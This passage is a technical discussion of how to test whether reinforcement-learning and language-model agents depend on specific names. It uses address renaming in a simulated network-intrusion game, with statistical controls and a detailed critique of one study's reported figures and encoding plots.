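This is the trained policy with the translator around it. It renames the state, asks π for an action and translates the answer back. Now take any episode s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on. If the relabelled policy plays the original task, the episode's probability is

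p(s₀) × π(ga₀ | gs₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(ga₁ | gs₁) × …

where p(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀. If the trained policy plays the renamed task, the renamed version of the same episode has probability

p(gs₀) × π(ga₀ | gs₀) × P(gs₁ | gs₀, ga₀) × π(ga₁ | gs₁) × …

The policy terms are identical. The transition terms are equal because the renaming is cosmetic, and the starting terms are equal if the tester has matched the starting states. Each step also brings the same reward. The two experiments therefore have the same win rate, average return and distribution of episode lengths.

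So the seen-to-unseen drop can be read as a comparison of two policies, π and π_g, on the same task, which means a harder task cannot explain the drop. For example, if π always retrieves from ash, swapping the names ash and elm gives a π_g that always retrieves from elm. If a policy depends only on roles, π_g is the same as π and the expected drop is zero. The argument also holds for agents with memory if s stands for the whole history and the translator renames all of it.

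A tester can rename the simulator or wrap the agent, whichever is easier. Wrapping the agent is usually safer, because renaming the simulator requires consistent changes to its firewall rules, starting positions and winning conditions.

### Add the controls

The proof assumes that the renaming is cosmetic and the code correct. Controls test those assumptions.

| Control | Result to expect | Likely problem if the result differs |
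|---|---|---|
| The same frozen agent with training names | About the score it reached in training | The agent did not learn the task, or the test set-up differs from training |
| New names in the simulator, translated back before the agent sees them | The score with training names | The renaming changed the task, or the translator has a bug |
| A random agent under both sets of names | Equal scores | One version of the task is easier |
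| Training names with the lists reordered | The score with training names | The agent depends on positions in a list |

The second row is the reverse-translation control. If the policy is greedy and both runs use the same random seeds, the tester can compare whole episodes step by step, which is a stricter check than comparing win rates. However, the control can't detect when both translators skip the same field, such as the log file. The agent then sees the old names there in both runs, so the control passes even though the renaming test leaks them.

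A random agent that picks uniformly from the available actions ignores names, so any difference beyond chance between its scores under the two sets of names comes from the task or the code. But random agents often play too poorly to reveal a small change. The random agent of Ondřej and colleagues won 6.0% of its episodes. With 500 episodes under each set of names, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 percentage points, enough to hide a sizeable relative change in difficulty. Random play takes little compute, and running 10,000 episodes under each set would reduce the error to about 0.3 points. Comparing how often the random agent reaches earlier stages of the task also helps, because it reaches them more often than it wins.

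Testers can also rename only the observations or only the actions. This can help show where the agent depends on names, but both versions change the task, so the results are easy to misread. Suppose ash holds the file and the tester swaps ash and elm in the observations alone, so the agent reads that elm holds it. An agent that reads roles perfectly answers "retrieve from elm" and fails, because the file is still on ash in the simulator, while an agent that has memorised "retrieve from ash" succeeds. The scores from these half-renamings should therefore never count towards the seen-to-unseen drop. Half-renamings are more useful for names that occur only in observations or only in actions, such as a tool name that the agent types but never reads.

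### Count assignments as well as episodes

Suppose a frozen agent wins 10 of 500 episodes under one held-out assignment, a win rate of 2%. The standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.0063

or about 0.6 percentage points. For rates this close to zero, a Wilson interval is more accurate than adding and subtracting two standard errors, and its 95% range is about 1.1% to 3.6%. An agent with no wins in 500 episodes could still have a true win rate of up to about 0.6%. So 500 episodes are enough to distinguish a 2% agent from a random agent that wins 6%.

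All of these figures come from a single assignment. Running more episodes makes the estimate for that assignment more precise, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform with other names. Ondřej and colleagues tested their most successful reinforcement-learning agent, which replaces addresses with descriptions of roles, under 100 random seeds. Its win rate had a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points across seeds, but every seed used the same held-out assignment, so this figure excludes variation between assignments.

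A formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent's true win rate varies between assignments with standard deviation τ. If the tester samples m assignments and plays n episodes under each, the standard error of the average win rate is

√(τ² / m + v / (mn))

where v is the average of p(1 − p) over assignments. Take an invented agent with an average win rate of 30% and τ = 10 percentage points, which makes v equal to 0.20. With 500 episodes under one assignment, the standard error is 10.2 points. Playing 10,000 episodes under the same assignment reduces it only to 10.0. Spreading the original 500 episodes over ten assignments, 50 each, brings it down to 3.7.

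An agent that does well on one new assignment may fail on most others. An assignment can count as passed if the agent's score stays within five points of its training score. At the 95% confidence level, one pass out of one rules out only failure rates above 95%, ten out of ten rules out rates above 26%, and twenty out of twenty rules out rates above 14%.

Results also vary between training runs. Ondřej and colleagues report that one DQN variant won 2.07 ± 2.36% of episodes under new addresses. If the second number is the standard deviation between trained agents, each tested for 500 episodes, it is nearly four times what chance differences between episodes alone would produce.

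A reasonable design trains at least five agents from different random seeds and tests each one under at least ten held-out name assignments. The tester subtracts each agent's new score from its score with the training names, which reduces the effect of differences in how well the agents learned. The results should include the score for every assignment, the average, and the spread across assignments and training runs. Both scores used to calculate each drop should also be reported, because an agent that wins only 3% of episodes with the training names can drop by at most three percentage points.

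### Seeded remapping in NetSecGame

Some simulators have renaming built in. In April 2026, Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame v0.2.0* announced that agents could pass a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, when they request a new episode. The seed also determines the new addresses, so testers can compare agents under the same assignment and replay an episode exactly. Stratosphere IPS's *Releases* adds that the server rejects a request for new addresses that doesn't include a seed.

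The code draws a new private address for the first internal subnet, moves the other internal subnets by the same distance, and keeps each machine's position within its subnet. It then updates the firewall rules, starting positions, winning conditions and any addresses in the goal description. This preserves the structure of the task but also part of the old names. A machine at 192.168.1.55 might move to 10.0.0.55. In the scenario of Ondřej and colleagues, the three servers that ordinary machines can reach have addresses ending in 2, 3 and 4, and this remapping would keep those endings. An agent that reads addresses as text could learn the endings and appear to generalise. A tester can prevent this by also using a translator to shuffle the machines within each subnet.

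Stratosphere IPS's *Configuration* describes a different method, which picks addresses at random within each subnet. According to the release notes, v0.2.0 changed the mapping, so results from different versions may not be comparable. Saving the mapping itself is also safer than saving only the seed, because the code sorts the current subnets as text before assigning new addresses, and the result can therefore depend on which addresses were in use before the reset.

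Addresses change only if the configuration file allows it and every active agent requests it. If either condition fails, the addresses stay the same, and performance won't drop even for an agent that has only memorised them. Checking that the test addresses differ from the training addresses detects this problem.

The remapping is not available in the simulator's WhiteBox variant, which gives agents the full list of actions when they join. For agents that need this list, such as Ondřej and colleagues' DDQN agent, the tester has to write a translator or prepare the renamed scenarios by hand.

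### Common errors

Old names can leak into a renaming test through logs, file names, error messages or memory that the agent keeps between episodes. If NetSecGame's remapping code has no replacement for an address in the goal description, it leaves the address unchanged and doesn't raise an error. Before a test with fresh names, the tester should search everything the agent receives for every training name.

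Renaming machines can change the order in which an agent lists them. NetSecGame stores the known machines as a set, which has no fixed order, so the agent's own code determines the order and may sort by address. Sorting by the old addresses before translating them to the new ones keeps every machine in its place.

New names should have the same format and token count as the old ones, or the tester should at least confirm that nothing is cut off. A language model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces of words or numbers, and 192.168.100.105 may take more tokens than 10.7.43.5. If the state description has a length limit, longer names can push the last facts out of it. One agent built by Ondřej and colleagues writes an address by filling a fixed number of blanks, set by the longest address in its training data. It could not write an address that needed more blanks, however well it had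 learned the task.

Ondřej and colleagues report that the win rate of their plain DQN agents fell by an average of 28 percentage points under new addresses, but the two groups they compared had different training. One group trained for 1,000 episodes on a single address assignment and then won 30.3% of its test episodes on that assignment. The other trained for 1,000 episodes on each of five assignments and won 2.3% on a sixth. The 28 points therefore combine the effect of new names with the effect of learning five assignments instead of one. A fair baseline would be the second group's win rate on its own five training assignments, measured after freezing the agents. That group won about 36% of its episodes late in training, which suggests that the real drop could be larger, but the agents were still learning and taking some random actions then.

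## A worked case: new addresses in a simulated computer network

Earlier tests of learned network agents changed other things along with the names. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, trained agents to defend a simulated network, then swapped the names of four user machines in one test and of two servers in another. Their best agent's penalty, summed over six test settings, rose from 57 on the original network to 166 in the first test and 172 in the second. But the swapped machines also ran different operating systems, and in the first test the attacker discovered machines along a different path. Wolk and colleagues think the agents did worse in the server test because they had learned defences that work only on particular operating systems. These scores therefore don't show how much the names contributed.

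Ondřej and colleagues designed their study, published in March 2026, to change the addresses and nothing else.

### The task and the rules of the test

The simulated network has two subnets, one for ordinary users and one for servers. The agent starts each episode in control of a random machine in the user subnet. To win, it has to find a certain file on one of the servers and send it to a machine outside the network.

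An episode ends when the agent wins or after 100 steps. A win adds 100 points and each step subtracts 1. Ondřej and colleagues also describe a 10-point penalty for failed actions, but most of their average scores fit a single deduction when time runs out. The highest possible total is 95, which matches a win in five steps, one for each type of action in the game (three kinds of search, gaining access, and retrieving). The limit of 100 steps is generous, since the example configuration that Stratosphere IPS publishes for the simulator allows an attacker only 25. Some of the agents below needed 50 or 60 steps for a typical win and would have done much worse under the 25-step limit.

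The researchers prepared six versions of the network with different address ranges. The agents that learn by playing trained on five versions and were tested on the sixth. Most were frozen during the test. The exceptions were MAML and Reptile, two meta-learning agents whose training aims to help them adapt quickly to new tasks. MAML played 150 practice episodes on the sixth version and updated itself three times before its scored episodes, and Reptile followed the same procedure.

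Conceptual Q-learning keeps its values in a table that identifies machines by description instead of by address. ReAct has no training on the task. It prompts a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, to reason about the current state and then choose an action. LLM-BERT also uses the language model to analyse the state, but smaller models choose the action. These were trained on ReAct's winning games from the five training versions.

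| Agent | Held-out win rate | Steps per episode | Steps per win | Training episodes | Special help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.0% | 98.5 | – | None | None |
| Single-buffer DQN | 2.07% | 99.0 | 10.3 | 5,000 | Hand-built features |
| Dual-buffer DQN | 2.47% or 3.07% | 97.8 | 15.3 | 5,000 | Hand-built features |
| Double DQN with text embeddings | 0% | 100 | – | Until convergence | Pretrained text encoder, full list of actions, extra training rewards |
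| Reptile | 2.76% | 98.9 | 58.4 | 100,000 | Hand-built features, practice on the test network |
| MAML | 40.0% | 84.8 | 62.0 | 100,000 | Hand-built features, practice on the test network |
| Conceptual Q-learning | 65.5% | 67.2 | 49.9 | 331,000 | Address-free descriptions, rules that discard useless actions, its own rewards |
| LLM-BERT | 51.6% | 57.7 | 29.2 | 890 winning games by ReAct | Pretrained language models |
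| ReAct | 95.1% | 31.2 | 27.8 | None | Pretrained language model, prompt with the last ten actions |

The agents differed in more than their method of coping with new names, so these results don't rank the methods. The conceptual agent trained on 66 times as many episodes as the DQN agents, and ReAct's language model already had a great deal of general knowledge. Ondřej and colleagues make the same point and treat each agent as a complete design. MAML may also have faced a different task, because its episodes varied the machine with the goal as well as the starting machine, whereas the general description of the scenario mentions only a random start.

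### Why did the DQN agents fail?

The two DQN agents differ only in their memory. The single-buffer agent keeps all its past steps in one store, and the dual-buffer agent has a second store for steps that made progress or won the game. Ondřej and colleagues trained each kind in two ways:

| Agent | Trained on | Win rate late in training | Win rate when frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-buffer | One version | 47.6% | 25.2% on the same version |
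| Single-buffer | Five versions | 37.2% | 2.1% on the sixth |
| Dual-buffer | One version | 51.5% | 35.4% on the same version |
| Dual-buffer | Five versions | 34.6% | 2.5% on the sixth |

None of the neural network's 12 inputs is an address, although the result looks like identifier binding. Three inputs describe the machine the agent acts from, six describe the target (for instance, how far the agent has got with it and whether it holds a known file), and three summarise the computer network discovered so far. A cosmetic renaming leaves all 12 unchanged. By the argument about relabelled policies in the previous section, the frozen agent should do equally well with any addresses, unless tied scores make its choices depend on the order of the list.

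One possible cause is the unequal training noted earlier, on one version or on five. There is some evidence that variety makes learning harder for this kind of agent. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) found that DQN did about as well as PPO when each learned a single level of a Procgen video game, although value-based agents usually lag behind when they train on many levels. But Procgen levels look different from one another, while five copies of one network should look identical to an agent that can't see addresses. For that agent, 5,000 episodes spread over the five copies should be five times as much practice at one task.

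Yet the agents that trained longer did worse even in training, by 10 points in one case and 17 in the other. Either the longer training harmed them or the five versions differ in some way that is reflected in the features.

The second possibility, that the versions differ in difficulty, deserves more attention than it has had. ReAct's wins took an average of 19 state-changing actions on the fourth training version and 9 on the fifth. This doesn't prove that the versions differ in difficulty, because a language model may react to the addresses themselves. But an agent in this simulator also starts with a list of neighbouring networks, as described earlier, and that could make some address ranges easier than others. The conceptual agent's results also suggest a difference. It doesn't see addresses, yet it reached a 95% win rate in four of its five training runs and only 65.5% on the held-out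 version. Its training stopped as soon as an evaluation passed 95%, which tends to inflate the final figure, though probably not by 30 points. Measuring random play on all six versions would help to show whether some are harder than others.

A greedy frozen policy can also get stuck, and the evidence for this is better. Even with the addresses unchanged, the single-buffer agent's win rate fell from 47.6% during training to 25.2% once it was frozen. Removing an agent's random actions normally improves its score, but if the agent tends to repeat a useless action, an occasional random choice may break the repetition. Ghosh and colleagues saw the same repetition in their image-guessing DQN. If freezing reduced the win rates of the agents trained on five versions by the same proportion, the single-buffer and dual-buffer agents would have won about 20% and 24% of their test episodes, respectively.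 Getting stuck would then explain half of the single-buffer agent's fall from 37.2% to 2.1%, and a third of the dual-buffer agent's fall.

The lengths of the winning episodes are only weak evidence for this, because the reported averages are inconsistent. The DQN agents' rare wins reportedly took 10 or 15 steps on average, which would suggest that the agents won quickly or never. But if every loss lasted 100 steps, the average length of all episodes implies that wins took about 51 steps on average for the single-buffer agent and 29 for the dual-buffer agent.

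Weak learning may be enough to explain much of the rest. None of the DQN agents won much more than half its episodes, even late in training. Jiang and colleagues warn that a gap between training and test scores means little without good training performance, since a random policy has no gap. In a later passage on the agents' behaviour, Ondřej and colleagues write that the single-buffer agent won about as often on familiar addresses as on new ones, and less often than random play on both. That contradicts the 25.2% in the table unless the passage is about the agent trained on five versions. If it is, that agent's win rate barely fell when the addresses changed, and the open question is why it won 37% of its episodes in training but failed as soon as it was frozen.

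MAML has essentially the same input features as the DQN agents and won 40% of its held-out episodes, so an agent with these features can play much better than the DQN agents did. (Ondřej and colleagues call the features identical but describe the three network-wide numbers differently for the two agents.) But MAML had 20 times as many training episodes, practised on the test network, and samples its actions instead of always taking the top one, which helps it escape loops.

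MAML also scores actions more sensibly than the DQN agent. Both networks produce five outputs for every candidate action, one for each action type. If the candidate is a retrieval, MAML uses only the retrieval output. The DQN agent picks the candidate with the highest output of any type, so it can choose a retrieval because that candidate's "search" output is high. With 40 candidates, it picks the largest of 200 numbers, only 40 of which match their candidate's type. This probably made learning harder, but it is equally harmful under old and new addresses, so it can't explain a drop in performance when the addresses change.

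Reptile had the same features, scoring, sampling, training budget and practice on the test network as MAML, but it won only 2.76% of its episodes. Its win rate had fluctuated during training without improving. An agent can therefore score as badly as the DQN agents simply because it never learned the task well.

Weak learning and looping together seem the most likely explanation for the DQN results, though a harder sixth version may also have contributed. There is no good evidence that these agents memorised addresses. Two short experiments would test this explanation. One would run the frozen agents on the five versions they trained on, and the other would let them take a few random actions on the sixth.

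### Figures that do not agree

The double DQN agent has the study's largest drop, from 100% on all five training versions to 0% on the sixth. But Ondřej and colleagues give its win rate on familiar addresses as zero in their section on behaviour. If that is its frozen score, its performance did not drop when the addresses changed.

Forgetting could reconcile the two figures, because the agent trained on the five versions one after another. In a three-task experiment in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), a network that trained on all the tasks together did as well as networks that trained on each separately, but a network that took the tasks in turn got worse at each one as soon as training moved to the next. The double DQN agent may likewise have reached 100% on each version during its turn and lost the skill afterwards, although its replay buffers should have offered some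 protection. Such forgetting would still be evidence of identifier binding, because an agent that treated all five versions as one task would have kept practising the first while it trained on the fifth.

There are also two descriptions of how this agent chooses an action. In one, the neural network takes an encoding of the state and has a separate output for every concrete action. In the other, it takes encodings of the state and one action, and scores the pair. Ondřej and colleagues mainly blame the text encoder for the agent's failure, but if each output belongs to a concrete action, even a perfect encoder might not have prevented it.

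The dual-buffer DQN agent has a held-out win rate of 2.47 ± 3.07% in one table and 3.07 ± 2.72% in another. The discrepancy matters little. It may be a copying error, since 3.07 is the spread in the first table and the average in the second.

A larger problem affects the conceptual agent's return, meaning its average total reward per episode. Ondřej and colleagues list it as 62.0, almost equal to ReAct's 63.9, and describe it as strongly positive. But the conceptual agent has its own reward scale, with 1,000 points for a win and a loss of 100 for running out of time. With a win rate of 65.53%, those two rewards alone give

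0.6553 × 1,000 − 0.3447 × 100 = 620.8

which is exactly the return in the agent's own results table. The comparison table shows a tenth of it. On the scale that the game uses for the other agents, the return is

0.6553 × 100 − 67.2 − 0.3447 × 10 = −5.1

where 67.2 is the average number of steps. The same formula reproduces the published returns of both DQN agents, Reptile and MAML to within rounding. So the conceptual agent wins often but slowly, and its return is close to LLM-BERT's −6.5, nowhere near ReAct's.

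### What the "±" figures mean

Ondřej and colleagues report ReAct's win rate as 95 ± 22% and suggest that the large variance shows sensitivity to chance events, such as the randomness in the language model's output. The 22 has a simpler origin. Each episode counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the standard deviation of such scores depends only on the win rate p:

√(p(1 − p)) = √(0.951 × 0.049) ≈ 0.22

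Any agent that wins 95% of its episodes has this spread, however dependable it is. An agent that wins half its episodes has a spread of 50 points. ReAct won 250 of 263 episodes, which gives its win rate a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% Wilson interval from 91.7% to 97.1%.

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a standard deviation describes how much individual results vary, while a standard error describes the uncertainty of their average and shrinks as results accumulate. Ondřej and colleagues mix the two in their win-rate column. LLM-BERT's figure of ± 3.16 is the standard error for 250 episodes at a win rate of 51.6%. As a standard deviation, the measure used for ReAct, it would be ± 50, and LLM-BERT would look like the less stable agent.

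The conceptual agent's ± 4.8 is a standard deviation over 100 random seeds. If each seed covered 100 episodes, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.75 points, so the choice of seed may have had no effect.

The random agent's ± 2.4 matches the standard error for 100 episodes. If it played only 100, it won six, and the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. The DQN averages are consistent with three trained agents playing 500 test episodes each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns that so few training runs often leave substantial uncertainty in an average, and recommends reporting intervals. The single-buffer agent's average is 3.9 points below random play, with a standard error of about 2.8 points for the difference. The DQN agents clearly did badly, but the data don't establish that they did worse than random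 play. The evidence of this is stronger for the double DQN agent, which never won.

### How far the results support the two hypotheses

Ondřej and colleagues tested the hypotheses that policies that depend on identifiers fail when the identifiers change, and that abstraction or adaptation reduces the drop in performance. They conclude that the results support both, though reducing the drop involves trade-offs.

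The first has moderate support, nearly all of it from the double DQN agent. That agent takes addresses as input, its encoder separates states by address, and it won nothing on the held-out version. The conflicting baseline and the use of only one held-out version weaken the case. The failures of DQN and Reptile add little support, because neither agent takes addresses as input.

The second hypothesis is about drops in score, so testing it requires a familiar score and a held-out score for each agent. For abstraction, the closest to such a pair is the conceptual agent's 95% in most training runs and 65.5% afterwards. It kept about two thirds of its wins, far more than the double DQN agent did. This is moderate evidence that an agent without addresses can transfer, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of abstraction, because the conceptual agent also had different rewards, rules for discarding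 actions, and a very large amount of training. A fair comparison would keep all of these and the Q-learning agent the same, and only put the addresses back.

The evidence that adaptation helps is weak. MAML won 40% of its episodes after practising on the held-out network, but Reptile had the same practice and won almost none. MAML's score on that network before practising would show how much the adaptation contributed.

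LLM-BERT won 52.2% of the time on the fifth training version and 51.6% on the sixth, but its wins took 29 steps on the sixth instead of 13. Some of that slowdown may come from the choice of baseline, since ReAct also needed the fewest useful actions on the fifth version. Neither language-model agent fits the two hypotheses well. ReAct had the highest win rate of all even though it reads every address as text, has no layer that hides them, and never updates its weights, so seeing identifiers was evidently not enough to make an agent fail.

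## Telling a failure of representation from a failure of execution

Suppose two agents have the same win rate, losing nearly every episode once the addresses change, but for different reasons. The first has found the file but keeps searching because it doesn't recognise the situation under the new names. This is a representation failure, and fixing it calls for a different way of encoding names. The second agent decides to retrieve the file but writes an address that doesn't exist. This is an execution failure, and a program that checks the agent's commands might be enough to fix it.

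Six tests, ordered roughly from least to most work, help to tell these failures apart. They are only worth running on an agent that does well with its training names.

| Test | Sign of representation failure | Sign of execution failure | Sign of another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the new names back | Score recovers | Score recovers | Score stays low: the task changed or the code has a bug |
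| Action profile and unfinished episodes | The early phase lasts much longer than with training names | The phases keep their order, but episodes run long | The early phase lasts just as long with training names: the agent never learned the task |
| Invalid and repeated actions | Valid actions that don't help, often repeated | Many rejected actions, or repeats that interrupt a sound plan | Blocking repeats helps a random agent just as much |
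| Distances between encodings | Renamed states lie far from their originals, or different states become alike | Renamed states lie close to their originals | Distances are small but the agent picks wrong actions: suspect the output layer |
| Supply true roles or the familiar encoding | Score recovers | Invalid or repeated actions continue | Score stays low with valid actions: suspect the output layer |
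| Retrain only the output layer | Score recovers slowly or not at all | Invalid or repeated actions continue | Score recovers quickly: the old output layer was at fault |

Reverse translation comes first because it can expose a fault in the renamed task or the code, which would end the investigation. It can't distinguish a failure of representation from a failure of execution, because the translator converts both what the agent reads and what it writes. Ondřej and colleagues don't report a reverse-translation control, so the evidence on their network agents begins with how those agents behaved.

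### Reading an action profile

Ondřej and colleagues define an action profile, the share of each action type at each step, as

P(a | t) = (1 / Nₜ) Σ 1[aₜ = a]

where Nₜ is the number of episodes still running at step t, the sum runs over those episodes, and 1[aₜ = a] equals 1 if the agent's action at step t has type a and 0 otherwise. If 400 of 500 episodes are still running at step 20 and the agent searches in 300 of them, the share of search is 0.75.

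Finished episodes drop out of the profile, which can make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose an agent wins 50 of 100 episodes within ten steps and never stops searching in the other 50. At step 20 its profile shows 100% search, although it carried out the whole plan in half its episodes. A profile therefore needs a curve beside it showing how many episodes are unfinished at each step.

Ondřej and colleagues plot this curve and count every episode that ends before step 100 as a win. That works for an agent that stops only when it wins or runs out of time. But LLM-BERT's losing episodes lasted 69 steps on average with training names, so many of them ended early and appear on the curve as wins. Plotting wins separately avoids the problem.

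A profile also needs a random agent for comparison, because the task favours some actions early on. No agent can retrieve a file before finding one, so even random play starts with search. Ondřej and colleagues found that their random agent's profiles looked similar with the training addresses and with new ones. They conclude that any systematic change in a trained agent's profile comes from its policy, not from the actions available.

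This goes slightly too far, because a trained agent reaches different states from a random one, and those states offer different actions. A better reference uses the states that the trained agent visited. For each state, the tester calculates the share of available actions that are searches, then averages these shares over the running episodes. An agent that searches 90% of the time shows no preference for searching if 18 of 20 available actions are searches, but a strong preference if only 10 of the 20 are.

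### What the network agents' profiles show

With training addresses, the single-buffer DQN agent moved from searching towards gaining access and retrieving during its first 18 steps. After that, the share of each type of action stopped changing, as would happen if the agent were stuck in a loop, repeating its last action in every unfinished episode. With new addresses, the agent searched for much longer, and many episodes ran until near the time limit.

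The agent's opening moves also changed, from examining individual machines under the training addresses to searching whole networks under the new ones. Its inputs contain no addresses, so something besides the names probably differed between the two runs, such as the agent's training or the features of the starting state.

The double DQN agent changed the most. With the training addresses, it moved slowly from search to gaining access, but with the new ones it kept taking early-phase actions until near the end. Reptile also rarely reached the later stages under new addresses, though it had never learned the task reliably. MAML got further than these two but still searched a lot. The conceptual agent's profile changed least among the agents that learn by playing, and ReAct kept the usual order of search, access and retrieval.

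LLM-BERT shows that a change of profile is not always a failure. One kind of search dominated its profile with training addresses, while retrieval took a much larger share with new ones. Ondřej and colleagues suggest that the agent completed the earlier stages more often with the new addresses. Yet its win rate was nearly the same, at 52.2% with training addresses and 51.6% with new ones.

The change may occur because episodes drop out of the profile when they finish. With training addresses, LLM-BERT's wins took 13 steps on average (standard deviation 7), so after about step 30 the profile contains almost only losing episodes. With new addresses, wins took 29 steps on average (standard deviation 14), so episodes that would end in a win stayed in the profile until about step 60. Computing separate profiles for winning and losing episodes would test this explanation.

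### Invalid and repeated actions

An invalid action is one that the simulator rejects or can't interpret. It helps to sort these actions by whether the agent used a training name that no longer exists, invented a name, broke the required format, or tried a valid type of action too early. Old training names are the most informative, since they show directly that the agent's output still depends on them. A low rate of invalid actions means little for agents such as DQN, which choose from a list of valid actions and so can't produce an invalid one.

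ReAct lost 13 of its 263 episodes on the held-out addresses. In twelve of these, it used up its allowance of invalid actions, and in the other it reached the step limit. Ondřej and colleagues call this kind of failure "interface-induced stalling", in which the agent has a suitable plan but gets caught in loops or invalid actions. ReAct also kept its phases in order, so execution failure best explains most of its losses.

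It is still somewhat unclear where the trouble began in the twelve episodes. They lasted 96.4 steps on average, out of a maximum of 100, whereas ReAct's wins took 28. The agent was in difficulty long before it ran out of steps, but the published figures don't show how many of those 96 steps were invalid. Ondřej and colleagues also don't break down the losses under the training addresses, so there is no evidence that new names made invalid actions more common.

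The loss analysis for LLM-BERT is less useful. Of its 121 losses on the held-out addresses, Ondřej and colleagues attribute 110 to "negative return" and 11 to the step limit. But the agent loses a point at every step and gains points only by winning, so every losing episode has a negative return, and the label doesn't explain why the agent lost.

LLM-BERT lost 48% of its episodes with the addresses it was trained on, almost as many as with new ones, so renaming does not explain why it fails. The comparison is not precise enough to rule out a small effect of renaming. If both runs had 250 episodes, the 0.6-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

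Both language-model agents repeated actions more often in losing episodes than in winning ones. Some of this difference is to be expected because losing episodes are longer, and an agent has more opportunities to repeat itself in 90 steps than in 30. Counting repeats only in the first 20 steps of each episode would make the comparison fairer.

Either kind of failure can make an agent repeat a useless action. A value-based agent that misreads its state may give that action the highest value and choose it at every step, while an agent with a sound plan may get stuck on one badly chosen detail. To separate these cases, the tester can block any action that has already failed to change the state, then rerun both the agent and the random agent under this rule. The comparison matters because the rule alone can greatly improve results. In the invented three-stage task described earlier, a player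 with no knowledge won 94% of the time by never repeating a failed action. Only an improvement well beyond the random agent's suggests that the agent already had a sound plan.

### How far apart are the encodings?

Ondřej and colleagues examined only the double DQN agent's encodings. The four clusters mentioned earlier, one for each address range, come from a UMAP plot. UMAP draws points with many coordinates in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together. The clusters suggest that equivalent states lie too far apart, which is the opposite of feature collapse.

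But a plot of this kind can't show how large the separation is. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that t-SNE, a related plotting method, can produce exactly the same clean clusters from strongly separated data and barely separated data. This is because adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the plot. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, so points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.20, a difference of 1.5%.

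The proof doesn't cover UMAP, but UMAP has a similar weakness. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review of such methods, the distance between two clusters in a UMAP or t-SNE plot does not indicate their distance in the original data. The review recommends using these plots to suggest hypotheses, then testing those separately.

The tester can do this by measuring distances between the original encodings. Let e(s) be the encoding of state s and gs its renamed copy. Two averages are needed:

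- the same-state distance, which is the average of ‖e(s) − e(gs)‖ over many states
- the different-state distance, which is the average of ‖e(s) − e(s′)‖ over pairs of states that share one set of names but call for different actions

If the first average is much smaller than the second, the encoder mostly ignores names. If it is larger, changing the names moves a state's encoding further than changing the situation does. The tester can get matching states by recording episodes under the training names and translating them into the new names. Calculating the second average under the new names also shows whether the encoder still separates different situations.

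As an invented example of what these distances can reveal, suppose an agent uses two coordinates, x and y. It retrieves if 2x − 1 − 0.5y is above zero and searches otherwise. In training y was always 0, so the weight on y stayed at its random starting value of −0.5.

| Names | Encoding before the file is found | Encoding after the file is found | Choice after the file is found |
|---|---|---|---|
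| Training names | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Retrieve |
| New names, encodings moved away | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | Search |
| New names, features collapsed | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | Search |

In the second row, the same-state distance is 3 and the different-state distance is still 1. The encoder separates the two situations as well as before, but the untrained weight on y lowers the score for retrieving from 1 to −0.5. In the third row, the same-state distance is only 0.5 on average, but the different-state distance under the new names is 0, so no later layer could tell the two situations apart. Both agents search forever, and their action profiles would be identical.

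The silhouette score, which Bergam and colleagues use to measure how well groups separate, puts such distances on a common scale. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its group and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all points, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For the four encodings in the first two rows of the example, taken together, the score is 0.68 when we group them by names and −0.31 when we group them by situation. If the encoder ignored names, grouping by situation would give the higher score.

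Some theory supports measuring same-state distances. In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) study agents that act on images and then meet new colours or backgrounds. They derive an upper limit on how much the score can change, and the most important factor in that limit is the distance between encodings of the same state. Their experiments on simulated control tasks agree with the theory. Because the result is an upper limit, a small distance keeps any drop in score small, but a large distance need not cause a drop. In the example above, an agent with a weight of 0 on y would be unaffected by the move.

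The four clusters are therefore good evidence that the double DQN agent's encoder responds to addresses, but weaker evidence that this caused the agent to fail. If the agent reached 100% on all five training versions, separate clusters did not stop it from learning. Its value network probably learned what to do in each familiar cluster and had nothing to apply to an unfamiliar one. Measuring the network's later layers would test this, since they might have removed some of the difference between addresses.

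### Measuring feature collapse

Researchers usually detect feature collapse by estimating how many independent directions a network's features use. Lyle and colleagues stack the last hidden layer's features for n states as the rows of a matrix and divide the matrix by √n. Each singular value of the result measures how strongly the features extend in one direction. The number of singular values above a small threshold ε is called the feature rank.

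Lyle and colleagues calculated feature rank from 5,000 states at a time in Atari games. In the difficult games they examined, agents with low rank mostly scored less than half the human average. In one run on a version of *Pong* with rare rewards, the agent made progress only after its features recovered from collapse. They conclude that a sufficiently high rank seems necessary for learning but does not guarantee it.

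Many newer studies use effective rank instead. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares pᵢ, and calculate

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm stable. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. A third measure, srank, is the smallest number of singular values that together make up 99% of the total. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the srank of an ordinary DQN rose from about 107 to about 119, out of a possible 128, while it learned a simplified version of *Breakout*.

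These measures can disagree. If the singular values are 94, 2, 2 and 2, the effective rank is about 1.3, but srank and feature rank (with ε = 0.01) are both 4. If all the features then shrink to a thousandth of their size, feature rank falls to 1, while effective rank and srank don't change. Of these measures, only feature rank can therefore detect features shrinking towards zero. Researchers who report "low rank" should name the measure they used.

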